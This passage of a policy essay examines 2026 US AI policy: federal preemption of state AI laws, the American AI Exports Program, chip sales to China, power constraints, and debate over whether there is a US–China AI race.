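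A later answer from Kratsios suggests he would oppose laws like SB 53 even if they cost startups nothing. George Whitesides, another California Democrat, asked him about the risk of AI systems that improve themselves. Kratsios said that the government should fund research on the subject but that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal largely with disasters that haven't happened.

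### The framework and the bills in Congress

The White House released the promised legislative framework on March 20, 2026. It ran to four pages and made 27 recommendations, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). Researchers at Georgetown University explain in CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that it binds nobody and names three things states should not regulate:

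- the development of AI
- the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it
- developers' liability when someone else uses their models to break the law

Besides zoning, states would keep their general laws, such as those against fraud. CSET points out that the second item is vague. It could cover the use of AI in hiring or health care, or be aimed at rules that make AI systems refuse harmful requests.

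The researchers also suspect that the administration wants Congress to stop states from regulating these things and then not regulate them itself. Kratsios's testimony partly supports this reading. He wanted existing agencies to handle AI in their own fields, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical diagnosis, and he called the EU's general AI law a mistake. So although he speaks of a national framework, he doesn't want one law covering every use of AI.

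Lawmakers have since moved toward stricter federal rules. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that the override would cover laws on AI development.

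On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and base each developer's duties on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California and New York had already protected small developers in a similar way.

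In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would go further. It would let the government block the release of unsafe models, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. The senators had not published any text. Later that month, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to adopt comprehensive AI rules immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

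Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The December order remains in place, and Democrats can't repeal it without Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

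Trump can't get a national law without Democratic votes. To get his single standard, Kratsios may have to accept more regulation than the "minimally burdensome" kind the order calls for.

### What lighter rules would do for AI growth

Kratsios named different obstacles in response to two questions at the January hearing. David Rouzer, a North Carolina Republican, asked about the main hurdle to innovation and suggested it was the lack of federal preemption. "That is certainly up there," Kratsios said. When Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, asked what most limited the country's physical AI capacity, Kratsios answered that "the growing bottleneck has been power."

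Both answers can be right, because an obstacle to new products need not be an obstacle to more compute. If the binding constraint is power or chips, repealing every state AI law would add no compute this year, even if it saved a startup $360,000 on lawyers.

Lighter rules could still increase the use of AI. A hospital might adopt a diagnostic tool earlier, or an employer might buy screening software it had avoided for legal reasons. Total use would rise if data centers had spare computing capacity. If they were full, the new customers would mostly push up prices or displace other users until companies built more capacity. In the longer run, the extra revenue could help pay for that construction.

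Of all state rules, those on data centers and power affect compute most directly, and Kratsios told the subcommittee that most permitting bottlenecks were state and local. Yet the proposed override would leave state data center laws alone, apart from general permitting reforms. So the administration has fought hardest against state laws that have little effect on how much compute the country can build.

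## Winning the AI race through adoption abroad

The administration wants more compute at home because it wants the US to win the AI race, mainly against China. At Davos in January 2026, Kratsios told Bloomberg that he thought of winning as adoption, in the US and around the world, and that topping a leaderboard means little if nobody uses the model. In May 2026, in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, he said that by "winning" the AI Action Plan meant "adoption, adoption, adoption."

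In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, says "the metric is market share." He wants most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and suggested measuring their share by counting tokens. Axios points out that Chinese tokens would be hard to count. A single market share figure could also hide mixed results. When a Chinese model runs on Nvidia chips, for example, American companies have sold the chips but lost the model's user.

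### How much domestic power matters

American power plants matter less if winning the AI race means adoption. More than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms are outside the US, according to *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a February speech in New Delhi. American companies can serve these people from data centers abroad, which run on other countries' electricity. A US power shortage limits adoption only if companies can't find enough sites abroad.

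Others define winning as having the most capable models. That depends less on the country's total power supply than on power at a few very large sites, because a leading developer can increase its compute by taking a larger share of what exists. Companies may also prefer to keep their most valuable models in the US, where they are easier to protect from foreign governments.

Domestic electricity supply matters most to people who think the first country to reach some threshold will gain a decisive and lasting lead. The usual threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. On this view, waiting a year for a grid connection could do far more harm than losing a data center's revenue, because the country might never catch up. Data centers abroad would be a poor substitute, since the host government could interfere with them at the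 critical moment.

In New Delhi, Kratsios called adoption "the critical bottleneck" in getting economic value from AI. He said the main limits on adoption in the US were public trust and regulatory certainty, and that developing countries also lacked money and technical skills. He mentioned energy only as one reason AI is expensive. Six weeks earlier at CES, he had reportedly named infrastructure as the main constraint on AI growth, but in New Delhi he named different constraints on adoption, which he counts as winning the AI race.

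### The American AI export program

The administration's main tool for adoption abroad is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered on July 23, 2025. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set it up, and the department announced it on the last day, October 21, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

The program promotes packages of technology that groups of companies, called consortia, offer to foreign governments and businesses. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required each package to cover five layers:

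1. chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. systems that prepare and label data
3. AI models
4. security for the models
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

A US company has to lead each consortium, which can apply before it has a buyer. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" can't be members or subcontractors. Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. A foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can also qualify if an American company adapts and supports it, unless the model is Chinese.

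The department presumes that a package has enough American hardware if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from US manufacturing. Reaching that share could be difficult, since most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan. The department can still approve packages that fall short.

Approved packages go on a "menu" that American diplomats show to foreign buyers. The companies may also get faster reviews of their export licenses and referrals to federal lenders, but approval doesn't guarantee a license or a loan.

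Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 30, 2026, deadline. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times the number expected, according to the news agency report *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). Officials also warned that they had too few staff for the growing work of commercial diplomacy.

*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department approved the first 33 packages on November 16. By then it had renamed the program, because a Trump order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," or SI, in official language. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 consortia, according to *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The department was due to open a second phase on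 November 30 for companies pursuing a single deal, which don't have to offer all five layers.

The approvals are not sales, but a more concrete agreement came a week later, apparently through separate talks between governments. Under the deal, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the US will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centers that American companies run there. The deal includes rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks.

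*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Stan reports that Salesforce's technology, for example, already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so the company has little need for an introduction to foreign buyers. The program would make more difference where a buyer is close to choosing a Chinese supplier. Under the call for proposals, packages for such markets would generally have a stronger case, but the department could approve packages for any country.

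Kratsios has also described the program's purpose in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In New Delhi he told foreign governments that it would give them sovereignty over their AI, saying that American companies "build it; it's yours." In the Milken interview three months later, he said the aim was to make developing countries "reliant on the American tech stack." A country can own a data center and still depend on the US for replacement chips, software and export licenses. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast transcript, R. David Edelman of MIT describes Europeans' fears that the US could cut off technology their companies had come to depend on.

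### Exporting chips when they are scarce

The effect of chip exports on US AI growth depends on whether chips or data center space is in shorter supply. Suppose chipmakers have chips for 1.0 GW and American builders have space for 0.7 GW. Exporting chips for 0.3 GW would not reduce new US compute, because the US had nowhere to plug them in. If there are chips for only 0.7 GW and space for 1.0 GW, the same exports would cut new US compute from 0.7 to 0.4 GW.

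Kratsios's support for exports therefore fits well with his claim that infrastructure is the main constraint, but less well with the evidence that chips were the scarcer input in 2026, when TSMC's most advanced production lines were full. Foreign orders could in principle pay for more factories, but chipmakers already had more orders than they could fill.

The Qatar deal is too small to change much. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, all 300,000 would draw 0.6 GW, while SemiAnalysis expected the US to add 21 GW of data center capacity in 2026. American companies will also run up to two thirds of the chips in Qatar, which will keep much of the compute under American control.

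### Selling chips to China

Chip sales to China are more controversial because the buyers there are also competitors. At Davos, Kratsios described a policy of keeping the best chips from China. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were off limits, and the newer Rubin chips would be too. But a rule issued that month allowed, with restrictions, sales of the H200, which is one step below Blackwell.

Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce the supply available to American customers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). This is hard to show during a shortage. The H200 doesn't use TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, but it needs high-bandwidth memory, which was also scarce.

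Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to licensing records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips companies had asked to sell. If all the approved chips were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, they would equal nearly 6 percent of the AI computing capacity that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January.

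Few of these chips may have reached China. The May records list the sales as "Approved, not shipped," and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s there. China has also held back sales. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for decades, writes in the Asia Society essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese companies need their government's approval to buy the chips. He adds that remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested none had been sold by spring 2026.

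Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued at an Axios event that selling chips to China defeats the aim of winning market share, because even older American chips help Chinese companies improve their models. Later at the event, Krishnan countered that the sales slow the progress of Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by taking revenue from them.

Krishnan's argument works only if Chinese companies would otherwise buy more Huawei chips, but Huawei can't make many. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* cites an analysis that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's exports add to China's compute without taking many sales from Huawei. Competition might still force Huawei to lower its prices and leave it with less to invest, though the Chinese government could make up the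 difference.

Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, thinks the controls limit Chinese developers' compute now but also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Chan doubts that Huawei's individual chips will ever match Nvidia's. China is trying to compensate by linking more chips together and making its models more efficient. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began and shows little sign of catching up. Anthropic has an interest in restricting Chinese rivals, as Nvidia does in selling to them.

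Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centers, which was legal because the controls covered chip sales but not remote use.

The administration moved to close this gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a license. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

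The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they report on their shipments. An American cloud company can therefore build in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one can, which works against Kratsios's promise of sovereignty.

### Chinese and American electricity

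By official figures, China added more than 500 GW of generating capacity in 2025, while the US added just over 50 GW. Graylin writes that China adds more each year than the rest of the world combined.

Much of the new Chinese capacity is solar and wind. But even if all 500 GW were solar, 65 GW would count toward meeting peak demand at PJM's 13 percent rating. Berkeley Lab's forecast implies that American data centers will add about that much to the US peak in six years. PJM's rating may not suit China's grid, but the gap is too large for the exact percentage to matter.

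These totals alone are weak evidence about AI, because most electricity goes to factories, homes and other uses. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the US, yet according to Epoch AI, the US has 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022. Anthropic lists "abundant and cheap energy" among China's strengths but says the country lacks the chips to compete. If so, a shortage of chips limits China's AI compute, and another 500 GW of power plants would barely increase it.

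Spare power still lets China run less efficient chips, which need more electricity for the same work. It also means China can probably put any additional chips to use quickly, whether it imports them or makes them itself. This strengthens the case against selling chips to China, since a chip sent there is unlikely to wait years for a grid connection.

When Bloomberg's interviewer asked how long the US would need to catch up with China on energy, Kratsios rejected the comparison and said the question was whether the US had enough energy to meet its own demand. For compute today, his test is better than comparing national totals, which include electricity that isn't used for AI, such as the power for Chinese aluminum smelters. The comparison would matter more if China's chip shortage eased. Edelman expects the US to struggle to bring enough power online both in the next 18 months and over the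 next five to ten years.

### Whether it is a race

Chan and Edelman both reject the idea of a single AI race. Chan says it "flattens everything." In his view, American developers are preoccupied with AGI, while China mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy, including in factories, hospitals and government offices. He expects the US to lead in software and China to innovate faster in robots and self-driving vehicles. Edelman thinks the race serves largely to justify US policies after the fact. The podcast's host, Ryan Hass, notes that the administration often cites the race to explain its push for more energy and less regulation.

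These critics mostly agree with Kratsios about what matters most. Edelman also cares less about who has the best model than about who spreads AI through the economy. They differ over how much one country loses when another adopts AI. The race framing fits the export program much better than it fits adoption at home. An American hospital that adopts an AI tool takes nothing from a Chinese factory that buys robots, but a government choosing who will build its national data center may pick only one supplier, and that choice can last for years.

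It is also unclear who leads by Kratsios's measure. American platforms have a billion users, but Graylin reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they can switch models easily and many are sensitive to price. Anthropic says businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the leading closed ones. Yet American companies have told Edelman privately that they use Chinese models because the models cost 5 percent as much.

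Graylin mainly disputes the idea that a country can gain a decisive lead in AI. He argues that AI has no finish line, that rivals copy advances quickly, and that several countries can prosper from AI at once. He notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He also says the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the US was tightening its chip controls. This shows that the controls didn't stop China from catching up, but the gap might have closed faster without them.

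Graylin compares US-China competition in AI to the Stag Hunt, a problem in game theory in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. He thinks the US is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to use. He recommends that both countries concentrate on practical uses first and pursue superintelligence together later. The comparison is flawed because, unlike the lone hunter, a country might well succeed in building superintelligence by itself. It works better for safety, where one country's precautions may achieve little if the other takes none.

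Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, though it defends the competition. It describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" on four fronts: the capability of models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic change AI brings. It ranks capability first, because better models also attract more users and have military uses, while Kratsios puts adoption first. Anthropic agrees with him on exporting American AI, but wants tighter chip controls so that democracies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

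Its strongest example is cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Even a temporary lead of a few months can be valuable because it gives defenders time to repair their software. Graylin counters that such leads are brief, since OpenAI soon released a model to the public that performed about as well on new cybersecurity tests.

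Anthropic also argues that a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. But Anthropic's American competitors create the same pressure. Chan describes US developers racing each other to AGI, and a two-year lead over China would not slow that race.
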